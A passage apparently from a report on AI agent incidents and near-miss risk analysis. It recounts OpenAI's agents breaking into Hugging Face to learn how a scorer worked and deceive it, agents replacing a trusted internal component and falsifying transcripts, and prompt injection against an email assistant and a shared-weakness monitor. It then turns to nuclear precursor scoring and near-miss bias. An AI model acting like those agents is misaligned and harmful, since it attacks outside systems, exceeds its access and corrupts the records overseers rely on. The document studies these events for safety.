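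OpenAI discovered its role partly by luck. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems, in activity separate from the Hugging Face break-in. While following this up, they found Hugging Face passwords and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own investigation, as Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, so it might have traced the attack without that alert.

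The technical report also records a near-miss inside OpenAI. Agents replaced a trusted component in the company's test systems with one of their own. Any machine that used the component could then have run the agents' version automatically during a routine start or restart. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did, but it does not credit a safeguard with preventing this, which suggests that the protection was accidental.

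OpenAI's new rule for alerts is the repair that best addresses the warnings. If the teams on call can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The new rule makes pausing the default when the teams are unsure. OpenAI is also strengthening the isolation of its tests, building tools to halt them quickly, and deciding in advance who can order a halt.

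OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI improved this monitoring using what it learned from the attack. As with Anthropic's search, a fairer test would use events the designers hadn't seen.

### How long the events went unnoticed

| Event | Began | Investigators recognised it | Delay | What revealed it |
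|---|---|---|---|---|
| The institute's agents act on the internet | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days | General security monitoring |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April | 24 July | About 3 months | A search of old records |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | About 7 months | Gathering records for METR |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | An alert about other activity, then contact with Hugging Face |

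The delays depended partly on how each event was found. The two that began with an alert took days to recognise, and those that depended on a search took months. The table can include only events that somebody eventually found, so it probably understates how long such events usually last. The institute took three days, but for the same reason this doesn't show that it would notice every such event that fast.

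Hugging Face's own defences ended the attack, much as the maintainer's refusal did in the institute's case. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, a week before OpenAI knew that the agents were its own. The organisations that Anthropic's models entered had no warning, and a laboratory can't count on its victims to tell it what its agents are doing.

OpenAI's nine days also cover only the last stage. A team first saw agents on the internet in late May, and OpenAI took nearly two months from then to recognise what the agents could do. Better detection alone would not have shortened that delay, because people inside the company already had the evidence.

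### What outside investigators could and could not see

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to control AI systems, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they studied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI did not pay for the work, but supplied about $400,000 worth of access to its models for the analysis.

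METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their account of the motive is also clearer than OpenAI's. OpenAI calls the agents' attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver of the attack, but adds that most of the agents already had the answers they needed. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Locking away the answers would not have removed that motive. The agents suspected that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version did not check this.

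The outside investigation also filled a gap in OpenAI's account. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omits the prompt its staff gave the agents. METR doesn't reproduce the prompt either, but explains that it clearly limited the agents to one method and warned that they would fail if they used another. Someone who read only OpenAI's report could have blamed a careless prompt. Anthropic's prompts, by contrast, set no limits on where its models could search.

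The outside researchers acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts selected for signs of the break-in. That sample favoured agents that took part, so it was a poor guide to what agents typically did. After the researchers raised the problem, OpenAI provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simpler rule, that covered the great majority of the agents involved.

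The agents had also falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. Every alteration the researchers found was a small and obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Nobody could read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so the researchers gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

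METR and Redwood could not replay the attack with the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. That was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it prevented the kind of test that had overturned Anthropic's first conclusions. A laboratory in this position could keep one copy of the model under strict isolation for its investigators.

OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It could remove non-public information from the published text, although METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR stands by its findings, but says that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions.

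The more serious limit was the investigation's scope. Almost all the researchers' evidence came from 7 to 13 July, and the terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards, response and planned repairs. The researchers could explain why the agents attacked, but not why OpenAI had let the tests continue after the earlier signs. CrowdStrike, a security firm, checked OpenAI's key findings, but it did so while advising the company and its lawyers.

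The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to go further by tracing such behaviour back to a model's training and judging whether the developer's fixes would address the cause, which could take weeks or months. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closer to this. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. The UK institute was also discussing a review with METR when it published its findings. The decision at OpenAI to let the run continue on 27 June remains a matter for the company's own review.

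## How much a failed attack should change the estimate of risk

After a near-miss, a firm has two numbers to estimate. The first is how close this attack came to doing harm, measured as the conditional probability of harm given the barriers that had already failed. The second is how likely future attacks are to succeed, now that the firm has seen this one. The two are easy to confuse, and a firm that confuses them can conclude from a narrow escape that it is safer than before.

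### How nuclear regulators score a close call

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has been calculating the first of these numbers since 1979. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme looks for precursors, which are events that could have formed part of a path to core damage, the overheating and melting of a reactor's fuel. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) traces the programme to a committee that asked in 1978 for real events to be analysed in the same way as hypothetical accidents. The NRC set up the programme the following summer, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island.

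The analysts use a model of the plant. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a loss of outside power, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. Some branches end in core damage. Each system has a fault tree, which breaks its failure down into smaller ones, such as a pump that won't start, each with a probability based on operating experience. The analysts combine the two kinds of tree to calculate the chance of core damage.

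To score a real event, the analysts edit the model to match what happened. The NRC's handbook, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), tells them to set the probability of the event that started the incident to 1 and that of every other starting event to 0. They mark the broken equipment as failed. Equipment that worked keeps its usual chance of failing, which the NRC calls the "failure memory approach". If the analysts instead treated everything that worked as certain to work, every near-miss would score zero.

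Suppose a plant loses outside power and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. If they fail independently, both will fail one time in 2,500. During this outage, one generator is already broken and the other starts. Leaving aside the rest of the plant, the event's risk score is one in 50, the chance that the second generator would have failed too, even though the plant still had power.

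Even when nothing has gone wrong and staff simply find a broken pump during a test, the NRC calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over the whole time it existed. If the pump could have broken at any point since its last successful test, the analysts count half of that interval plus the repair time, usually up to a maximum of one year. The same approach suits AI systems well. If a company's approval rule has ignored an assistant's replies since June, the company has been exposed every day since then, not only on the day an attacker exploited the gap.

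The first screening removes about 85 per cent of the reports that nuclear plants submit to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). The NRC calls a fault a precursor if it raises the probability of core damage by at least one in a million. A precursor is "important" if the increase is at least one in 10,000, and "significant" if it is at least one in 1,000, in which case it is reported to Congress. For events that shut the reactor down, the lowest threshold can be higher than one in a million, so that routine shutdowns don't count.

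### The hole in the lid at Davis-Besse

In February 2002, staff at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found cracks in three of the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. During repairs in March, one nozzle tipped over onto its neighbour. According to the brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, sound steel would have held it in place. Acid from leaking coolant had corroded through the lid beside the nozzle, leaving only the stainless steel lining, about 9.5 mm thick.

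The lining was there to resist corrosion. The NRC notes that it was "not intended to provide structural integrity", so the protection it gave by holding back the reactor's pressure was accidental. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant and the emergency systems would have had to take over.

The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) estimated that the hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse increased the probability of core damage by 6 × 10⁻³, or about one in 170. The estimate was not higher because the lining might have held for longer, and the emergency systems might have coped if it hadn't. It would have been lower if those systems had been in good order, but debris could have clogged the sump that collects spilled coolant for reuse, and the pumps that inject water at high pressure might have degraded while running. The analysts included these faults because they affected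 the barriers that would have been needed if the lining had failed. In the NRC's list of July 2024, Davis-Besse is the most recent significant precursor.

Scores can be far higher when people have to improvise. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* cites an NRC estimate of 39 per cent for the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant. Workers saved the reactor with spare parts that the plant was not required to stock, and with alternative pumps and power supplies that received less thorough testing than safety equipment.

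The programme doesn't analyse security-related reports, which is a reason for caution in applying its arithmetic to attacks. Engineers can measure a pump's failure rate over many years, but an attacker chooses when and how to attack. An AI company is unlikely to produce a meaningful estimate as precise as 6 × 10⁻³. It can still copy the procedure by treating the barriers that failed as failed and not assuming that those that held by luck would always hold.

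Replaying the attack on the email assistant 50 times without the size limit shows how much the result depends on which failures the investigator takes as given.

| Failures taken as given | Runs | Thefts | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mail filter missed the message | 50 | 3 | 6% |
| The assistant also obeyed the hidden order | 9 | 3 | 33% |
| The assistant also found the bid | 5 | 3 | 60% |

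In the real attack the assistant had obeyed and found the bid, so 60 per cent is the best of these estimates of how close the attack came. The 6 per cent is an estimate of the risk from the next message of the same kind. The figures in the table are all imprecise. For example, three thefts in nine runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7 to 70 per cent.

### One event, two opposite conclusions

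To estimate the risk from future attacks, the firm has to combine the near-miss with what it believed before. The beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), is a convenient way to describe a belief about an unknown rate. If the firm's belief is Beta(*a*, *b*), it is roughly as confident as if it had seen the barrier hold *a* times and fail *b* times, and it estimates the barrier's chance of failing as *b*/(*a* + *b*). After each new attack, it adds one to *a* if the barrier held, or one to *b* if it failed.

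Suppose a firm's belief about its mail filter is Beta(9, 1), so it estimates the chance of failure at 1/10, or 0.10. A hostile message gets through the filter, and the theft fails only because the attacker mistyped an address. The filter still failed, so the belief becomes Beta(9, 2) and the estimate rises to 2/11, or 0.18.

Now suppose that the firm records only whether it suffered any harm. It starts with the same belief, Beta(9, 1), but this time about whether attacks end harmlessly. This one did, so the belief becomes Beta(10, 1), and the estimated risk falls from 0.10 to 1/11, or about 0.09. The same event nearly doubled the first estimate but lowered this one. The arithmetic is right in both cases, but the second calculation treats the attacker's spelling mistake as evidence that the firm is secure.

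The size of the change depends on how much evidence the firm had before.

| Starting belief | Failure estimate before | After recording that the filter failed | After recording only "no harm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(9, 1) | 0.100 | 0.182 | 0.091 |
| Beta(90, 10) | 0.100 | 0.109 | 0.099 |
| Beta(900, 100) | 0.100 | 0.101 | 0.100 |

A firm that has tested its filter a thousand times learns almost nothing about the filter's average performance from one more miss. Most firms that deploy AI agents are closer to the top row, or should be, because a supplier's assurance that a filter stops 90 per cent of attacks is weaker evidence than a thousand tests.

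A near-miss can raise or lower the estimate of risk. The chance that an attack does harm is the chance that the filter fails, multiplied by the chance that nothing else then stops the attack. Suppose the firm knows nothing about the second factor and starts with Beta(1, 1), which gives 0.5. The overall risk is then 0.10 × 0.5, or 0.05. After the near-miss, the chance that nothing else stops the attack drops to 1/3. The overall risk rises to 0.061 with the weak belief about the filter, but falls to 0.036 with Beta(90, 10), because in that case the firm already knew how often the filter fails and has mainly learned that something else can stop an attack.

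The estimate should fall this way only if whatever stopped the attack will still be there next time. It might be if the attack failed because the computer has no route to the internet. If the attack failed because the attacker mistyped an address, it won't be, and the firm should leave out the second factor and use 0.18.

The NRC tells its analysts not to use this kind of updating to score an event, because it is "a different calculation" from working out how serious the event was. The handbook adds that updating assumes the old and new evidence are consistent. If the filter missed the message because somebody changed a setting last week, its earlier successes are evidence only about the old setting, and the firm should start again with a much less certain estimate of the filter's reliability.

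### An attacker who tries again

Three thefts in 50 replays suggest a success rate of 6 per cent per attempt, but 50 is a small sample, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 1 to 17 per cent (1.25 to 16.5 before rounding). If the true rate were at the lower end, three or more thefts would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time, and if it were at the upper end, three or fewer would be equally rare.

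The stranger can also write more than once. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one theft in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.94²⁰, or 71 per cent, and the two ends of the interval give 22 per cent and 97 per cent. So after 50 replays the company still can't tell whether 20 messages would probably fail or almost certainly succeed. With 30 thefts in 500 replays, the range would narrow to roughly 55 to 85 per cent. Replaying an email assistant costs so little that stopping at 50 would be hard to defend.

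The formula treats every attempt as independent, with the same chance of success. The next table shows how much this assumption matters, using hypothetical alternatives that all start from the same 6 per cent.

| What happens over 20 attempts | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| Each attempt has an independent 6% chance | 71% |
| The company blocks the attacker after five attempts | 27% |
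| The attacker learns, and gains one percentage point per attempt | 97% |
| 6% of companies are open to every attempt, and the rest to none | 6% |

The last row describes many ordinary software flaws, where a company either runs the faulty version or doesn't. It can't fully describe the email assistant, because the same message in the same system sometimes worked and sometimes didn't. A real attack probably falls between these cases. Some of its uncertainty comes from chance in each attempt, and some concerns facts about the target that stay the same from one message to the next.

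The most worrying alternative is that the attacker learns. The replays used only one message, which the stranger wrote without seeing how the assistant would react. A patient attacker would drop the wordings that get no reply and build on the ones that do, so the company should test a range of hostile messages before it quotes any rate. The rate also applies only to the model version it tested.

### Barriers that fail together

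Multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities is safe only if the barriers fail independently. Engineers call the failure of several barriers from one shared weakness a common-cause failure. The simplest model in the NRC's handbook splits a barrier's failure probability, *Q*, into the probability that it fails on its own, (1 − *β*)*Q*, and the probability that the whole group fails together, *βQ*.

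Suppose a firm uses one language model as its assistant and a copy of it as the monitor, and each misses a hidden order 10 per cent of the time. If their misses were independent, both would miss the order 1 per cent of the time. If a fifth of each model's misses have a shared cause (*β* = 0.2), both miss it in about 0.02 + 0.08², or 2.6 per cent, of cases. Once the firm has seen the assistant obey the order, the chance that the monitor missed it too is then about 26 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if the misses were independent.

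The 0.2 is invented, and any such figures for AI systems would be largely guesses. Even the NRC, which has data on 341 common-cause failures from 1989 to 2021, has trouble estimating them for reactors. About a tenth of those failures affected similar equipment in more than one reactor unit, so for shared failures between units, analysts following the handbook multiply the usual factors by 0.1 until better research is available. The link between AI customers could be much stronger, because they may be renting the same model. A hidden order that works at one firm is therefore evidence about the risk to all the others.

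When one pump fails, plant operators often test an identical pump, find that it works, and argue that the failure was isolated. The NRC doesn't accept this as a reason to lower the chance of a shared failure. The second pump will usually pass even when both share a weakness, so a pass is weak evidence that the failure was isolated. According to the NRC, leaving the shared-failure probability at its usual value after a failure always underestimates the risk.

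The same goes for a firm that shows the hostile message to its monitor once and sees it raise the alarm. But a monitor is much easier to test than a pump. If it catches the message in all 500 runs, and a few hundred variations of it too, the firm has good reason to think the monitor doesn't share this particular weakness.

### The failures nobody counted

All these estimates need an accurate count of failures, and a filter's failures are harder to see than its successes. Suppose that the logs show 90 quarantined messages and staff have noticed 10 that got through, which suggests that the filter misses 10 per cent. If staff notice only one in five of the messages that get through, then 50 got through and the filter misses 36 per cent. The firm in the earlier example may have started with Beta(9, 1) only because it undercounted failures in this way.

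Incomplete reporting is less of a problem at nuclear plants. The law requires them to report failures of safety functions, and the NRC keeps inspectors at every site, so Sattison considers compliance "virtually absolute". Most uses of AI carry no duty to report. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of AI incidents reflects people's willingness to report and the amount of use, as well as the harm per use. They also warn against treating missing data as an absence of harm.

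Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating the growth of harm and the growth of use separately, then comparing them. If reports of failed prompt injections doubled in a year while the use of agents tripled, the number per use fell by a third, provided that people were as likely to report them as before. A steady bias in reporting has little effect on this comparison, but a sudden burst of press interest would distort it. They recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

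Counting database entries can also mislead. In a worked example on chatbots and self-harm, 12 entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because some entries described a single person while others summarised a whole platform.

### Imagining a worse outcome

Serious attacks on AI systems are still too rare for a firm to learn much by counting them. Gordon Woo, who models catastrophes for the insurance industry, proposes learning more from past events by asking how each could have turned out worse. He calls these worse outcomes downward counterfactuals. People more readily imagine how a disaster could have been avoided than how a harmless event could have become one, so the exercise tends to reveal dangers a firm hasn't listed.

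An obvious way the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM could have been worse for its users was if it had lacked the bug that froze a researcher's laptop. Somebody carried out an attack much like that in October. Anyone who had worked through this scenario in April would have asked how long a quiet version could stay on PyPI and which of LiteLLM's defences would detect it.

The method becomes arbitrary when it involves many changes, because enough of them can turn even a trivial attack into a disaster. In the Amazon Q attack, correcting the syntax error is one small change, and AWS could have tested it. A worse scenario might also assume that most users had the command-line tool, that the model obeyed, that the users' cloud accounts had wide permissions and that their backups failed. If these four conditions are independent and each has an even chance, the probability that all of them hold is one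 in 16, yet the scenario is no less vivid than the one with a single change.

Analysts using the NRC's procedure also consider worse outcomes, but they assign a probability to every change they make to the real event, so an unlikely scenario gets a low score. A firm without a model that provides these probabilities can still change one detail at a time, prefer changes that a replay can test or that have happened elsewhere, and write down how likely each change is before looking at how bad the result would be. This produces a list of paths to investigate, which shouldn't be counted in the firm's statistics as successful attacks.

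### Whether counts of near-misses predict harm

The best-known claim about near-misses and harm comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. He wrote in 1931 that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Many safety managers took this to mean that reducing small accidents would reduce major ones in proportion.

Critics object that nobody can now check the records behind Heinrich's figures, and that severe accidents often have different causes from minor ones. For example, a campaign against trailing cables will prevent many bruises but no explosions. Heinrich did give the ratio for accidents of the same kind, and much of the trouble comes from applying it to everything that happens on a site. But even for accidents of one kind, there is no reason to expect the same ratio in a sawmill and an office.

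The nuclear records are more useful because analysts scored each event as well as counting it, and the scores show an improvement that the counts don't. The analysts identified 169 precursors for 1969 to 1979 and 58 for 1980 and 1981. Sattison describes the yearly number as about the same in both periods, although division gives about 15 a year and then 29. On either reading, the count didn't fall. But the estimated frequency of severe core damage fell by a factor of 14, from 2.3 × 10⁻³ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor per year, because the later events were less serious.

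The count can also change when nothing has changed at the plants. The programme listed 63 precursors for 1987 but 32 for 1988, after it stopped counting events that scored below one in a million. By that standard, the 1987 figure was 33. In 1990, analysts listed 28 precursors and set aside another 53 potentially significant events as impractical to analyse or too poorly documented. Sattison concludes that nobody should infer an overall trend in risk from the programme's reports, because its methods changed so often.

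Adding up the scores is more informative than counting events, because a few events account for most of the risk. In June 1985, Davis-Besse, the plant where the corroded lid was found in 2002, lost the water supply to its steam generators. The operators then cut off the emergency supply by mistake, and a relief valve failed to close properly. That event scored about one in 100. The programme listed 63 precursors for that year, 61 of which scored below one in 1,000. Even if each of those 61 is counted at the top of its range, they add up to less than the Davis-Besse event.

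Sattison would rank types of precursor both by how often they occur and by how much risk each carries, since the two rankings reveal different weaknesses. In AI security, if a hundred hidden instructions get past the mail filter and the model ignores them, that is a reason to fix the filter. A single attack that gets past every defense and fails because of a typo is more urgent, although it adds only one to the count.

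Sbriz recommends near-misses as risk indicators but classes them as lagging ones, because they record what has already happened. They can still give some warning if the firm counts each kind of attack separately and looks equally hard over time. A rise in the number of hidden instructions that reach the assistant is then a fair sign that theft by this method is becoming more likely, but it does not indicate whether somebody is about to steal the token used to publish the firm's software.

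## Why organisations treat near-misses as successes

Near-miss bias is the tendency to judge a risk as smaller, or a decision as better, because a close call ended without harm. A firm with this bias can learn that a hostile message got past its mail filter and still become more confident. Calculating the risk more carefully won't fully correct the bias, because the people doing the calculation usually know how the attack ended.

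### Judging a decision by its outcome

Near-miss bias is partly a case of outcome bias, which means judging the quality of a decision by a result the decision-maker couldn't have known. The classic experiments are in Baron and Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), where 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

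In one case, a doctor decides to operate on a man with heart pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8 per cent of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the doctor had the same information in both versions.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should have counted. Seven said no but had shown the bias anyway. Four students said they had ignored the outcomes, yet each had rated the successes higher on average. Telling a review team to disregard the outcome is therefore unlikely to be enough.

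A later experiment, with 40 participants, used simple gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, so nobody could suspect that the decision-maker had known more than they did. In one, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the $200 instead, they rated that choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and only 9.3 if it would have won. A manager who delays an AI agent's launch to fix a permission setting is in a similar position to the man who took the $200. If it turns out that nobody attacked in the meantime, the delay looks like a waste.

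Twenty students is a small sample, but a larger study found the same effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, registered their hypotheses in advance and repeated the heart case online with 692 people. Ratings after good and bad outcomes differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary), compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original study. Even among people who said that outcomes should not count, the difference was 0.64.

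The bigger effect probably comes from a change in study design. The students in Baron and Hershey's study rated both versions of each case, and many remembered their first rating and repeated it. Each of the later participants saw only one outcome, as does a firm reviewing a failed attack.

Baron and Hershey gave participants all the odds, but they accept that a bad result can be fair evidence of a bad decision when a judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. After a failed attack on an AI agent, nobody knows the true odds, so the firm should learn something from what happened. However, an attacker's typing error is no evidence about whether the firm was right to give the agent access to its files.

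### The manager who got lucky

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested how people judge a manager when the good outcome is plainly due to chance. They asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of an uncrewed space mission who had cut corners under time pressure. In one version the mission succeeded, in another a design flaw caused trouble but the spacecraft survived because of where the sun happened to be, and in the third the mission failed.

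Participants rated the lucky manager about as well as the successful one, and both significantly better than the manager whose mission failed. NASA experience did not remove the effect. Participants may have been too kind to the lucky manager or too hard on the one who failed, and the ratings can't show which. Dillon and Tinsley emphasise the leniency towards the lucky manager, and argue that an organisation loses a chance to learn when it doesn't hold managers accountable for near-misses.

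Pilots make a similar mistake. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* describes a study in which 142 pilots read fictional scenarios about pilots who took off in doubtful weather without being qualified to fly on instruments. The participants treated the close calls much like the safe flights, although a close call may need far more luck to end well.

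None of these experiments tested security staff or AI developers. Security staff might be less biased, because their work trains them to imagine an attacker trying again, or more biased, because they see so many attacks that do no harm. The results for NASA staff and pilots are a reason to expect some bias in security staff and AI developers, but its size could differ.

A second set of studies examined what people do after a near-miss. Participants ran a simulated Mars rover day by day and were given estimates of the damage its wheels might suffer. Dillon and Tinsley gave one of two groups an extra paragraph with near-miss information. That group chose the riskier option more readily because the danger felt smaller to them.

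That could have been reasonable, because a rover surviving a hazard is some evidence that the hazard is survivable, and, as the mail filter calculations showed, a near-miss can properly lower an estimate of risk. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation, but their analysis suggests that participants felt safer without necessarily believing that failure had become less probable. They speculate that the feeling comes from association and the probability estimate from applying rules, so one can change without the other.

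After a near-miss, a firm may still list the risk as 10 per cent in its register, while its staff give the email assistant access to more folders and stop reading the daily summary. An auditor who looks only at the register would miss this change, so it would be better to compare the assistant's permissions and the checks staff actually carry out before and after the near-miss.

Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, ties risky choices after near-misses to base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how often something happens in general. Construal level theory predicts that people neglect base rates more when they think about an event in concrete detail. So a team absorbed in the details of one near-miss may forget that the same filter has missed 40 other messages this year.

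The bias also affects people's decisions about their own safety. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) reports that members of the public and professional risk experts who had experienced a near-miss with a flood or hurricane took less protective action against the next one, measured partly by how much insurance they chose.

### When a close call makes people more careful

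Some near-misses have the opposite effect. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios about a cruise, a household facing a hurricane, and an oil rig in the path of a storm. They count a good outcome as a near miss only if it depended on chance, so an attack stopped by a working safeguard would not qualify.

The effect of a near-miss depends on how people interpret it. People who see it as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the next danger and take more risk, a finding that Schneier (2015) brought to the attention of computer security readers in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*. People who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more precautions. Researchers call the first kind of near-miss "resilient" and the second "vulnerable".

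The terms "near-miss" and "false alarm" can mislead, because one event can be both. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, which presents the views of risk communication specialist Peter Sandman, treats them mainly as ways of seeing an event. Sandman thinks that most people find near-misses reassuring, and that before a disaster only safety professionals routinely see them as warnings, while everybody else sees them as false alarms.

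Someone writing a weekly report could accurately describe the attack on the manufacturer's email assistant as "The mail server blocked an unauthorised attachment" or as "The assistant tried to send our confidential bid to a stranger, and only a file size limit stopped it." A director who read the first description would probably move on to the next item.

Organisations are sometimes right to see a failed attack as evidence of resilience. That would be fair if a tested allowlist had stopped the attack, but not when a size limit happened to stop it.

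People also differ in whether they tend to see a near-miss as a sign of vulnerability or resilience. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* presents a ten-item scale for measuring this tendency, developed with 298 online respondents. Scores on the scale helped to predict how people responded to an imaginary disaster. If one person at a firm classifies every near-miss, the firm's records will partly reflect that person's temperament. Having two people classify each event separately and discuss any disagreement would be a simple check.

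### Damage that came to seem normal

A long run of near-misses can change what an organisation regards as a fault. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. Challenger was the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

Rubber rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage these rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had eroded one. They studied the damage, concluded that a ring could lose more rubber than that and still seal the joint, and accepted the risk. Later flights had more ring damage but landed safely, which seemed to confirm that the engineers were right. In Vaughan's account, engineers and managers took each case through NASA's formal reviews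 and gradually came to expect damage that had once surprised them, without anyone having to break a rule.

On the evening before the last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that the cold might stop the rings from sealing. The flights with ring damage had launched at a wide range of temperatures, so the danger of cold was hard to see from those flights alone. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also looked at the undamaged flights, and found that rings had been damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or warmer and on all four at 63°F (17°C) or colder. This comparison requires separate records of clean flights and near-misses, which are hard to keep in an organisation that files both as successes.

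Charles Perrow, another sociologist, objected that Vaughan's explanation leaves out power. The engineers had recommended against launching, and their managers overruled them after NASA challenged the advice. Perrow saw this as managers using their authority, rather than as the result of a culture in which people had stopped noticing a fault.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If staff no longer see a fault, somebody has to compare current practice with the original limit. If they see it but lose the argument, somebody needs the authority to stop the launch. Both remedies seem to have been needed before the Challenger launch, since years of accepted damage had made the warning sound weaker than it was, and managers still chose to reject it.

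Hindsight is also a problem, because Vaughan started from a disaster and traced the decisions back. Organisations relax their limits all the time, often correctly because the first limit was too strict, and nobody investigates these cases. AIHA likewise warns that precursors are easier to pick out after an accident. A fairer test of whether an organisation is normalising a fault is to ask what justified relaxing each limit. A new experiment or a repaired design is a better reason than the fact that nothing bad has happened yet.

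Peter Madsen, a business professor who has studied near-misses at airlines, proposes a similar search, according to Newswise. He would look for events that the industry once considered unacceptable but that people now accept because they happen so often. He also warns that airlines, whose data collection is otherwise successful, may be overlooking near-misses that seem benign.

### Normalisation in AI agents

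Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who has found many prompt injection flaws, applied Vaughan's idea to AI in his 2025 essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He argues that companies have come to trust the output of language models, although it is unpredictable and an attacker may have influenced it. Because trusting it has mostly gone well so far, they mistake the absence of a successful attack for security.

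Rehberger's evidence consists of examples of companies releasing agents while their own documentation warns users about prompt injection and stolen data, and of agents destroying data by mistake. These examples show that companies accept the risk, but not that they came to accept it because earlier incidents did no harm, which is the distinctive part of Vaughan's claim. A company may have understood the danger from the start and decided that the product was worth it. To show normalisation, Rehberger would need a dated sequence in which a company set a limit, an agent crossed it without harm, and the company then relaxed the limit for that reason.

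The UK AI Security Institute's experience in 2026 is a closer match, because the institute kept allowing agents open internet access after the models had become more capable. OpenAI's warnings before the attack on Hugging Face are a weaker match, because responders repaired the internal service that agents had taken over rather than accepting the takeover as normal.

### What investors reward

Investors may make near-miss bias worse. Schuetz and co-authors found in 2025 that investors respond positively to near-misses involving ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. This response may be reasonable when a firm's own defences stopped the attack, since a real attack can be a more convincing test than an audit.

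An investor usually can't see whether an attack failed because the firm had tested its backups or because the malware crashed. If the market rewards the good outcome either way, the firm does best to report that outcome, credit its safeguards and say little about the barriers that failed. It also has less reason to pay for an investigation that might show it was lucky. But a flattering first account can be awkward to correct. AWS first reported only an attempted change to Amazon Q, and later had to admit that it had shipped the code.

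Companies publish few near-misses partly because they fear for their reputations. A favourable response from investors should reduce that fear, so companies will probably announce more near-misses, but reveal less about them than they should. Investors could improve these announcements by asking what stopped the attack and whether it would stop the same attack again.

### Correcting the judgement

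Describing an event by how close it came to causing harm has the best experimental support, because Tinsley and colleagues found that how people interpret a near-miss changes what they do. A report on the email attack should therefore name the barriers that failed before mentioning that no file was lost. It should also include the success rate from the replays, partly because of Kirshner's point about concrete detail.

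Managers can encourage people in advance to examine near-misses more critically. *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) reports three studies in which messages from an organisation had this effect on MBA students and NASA staff.

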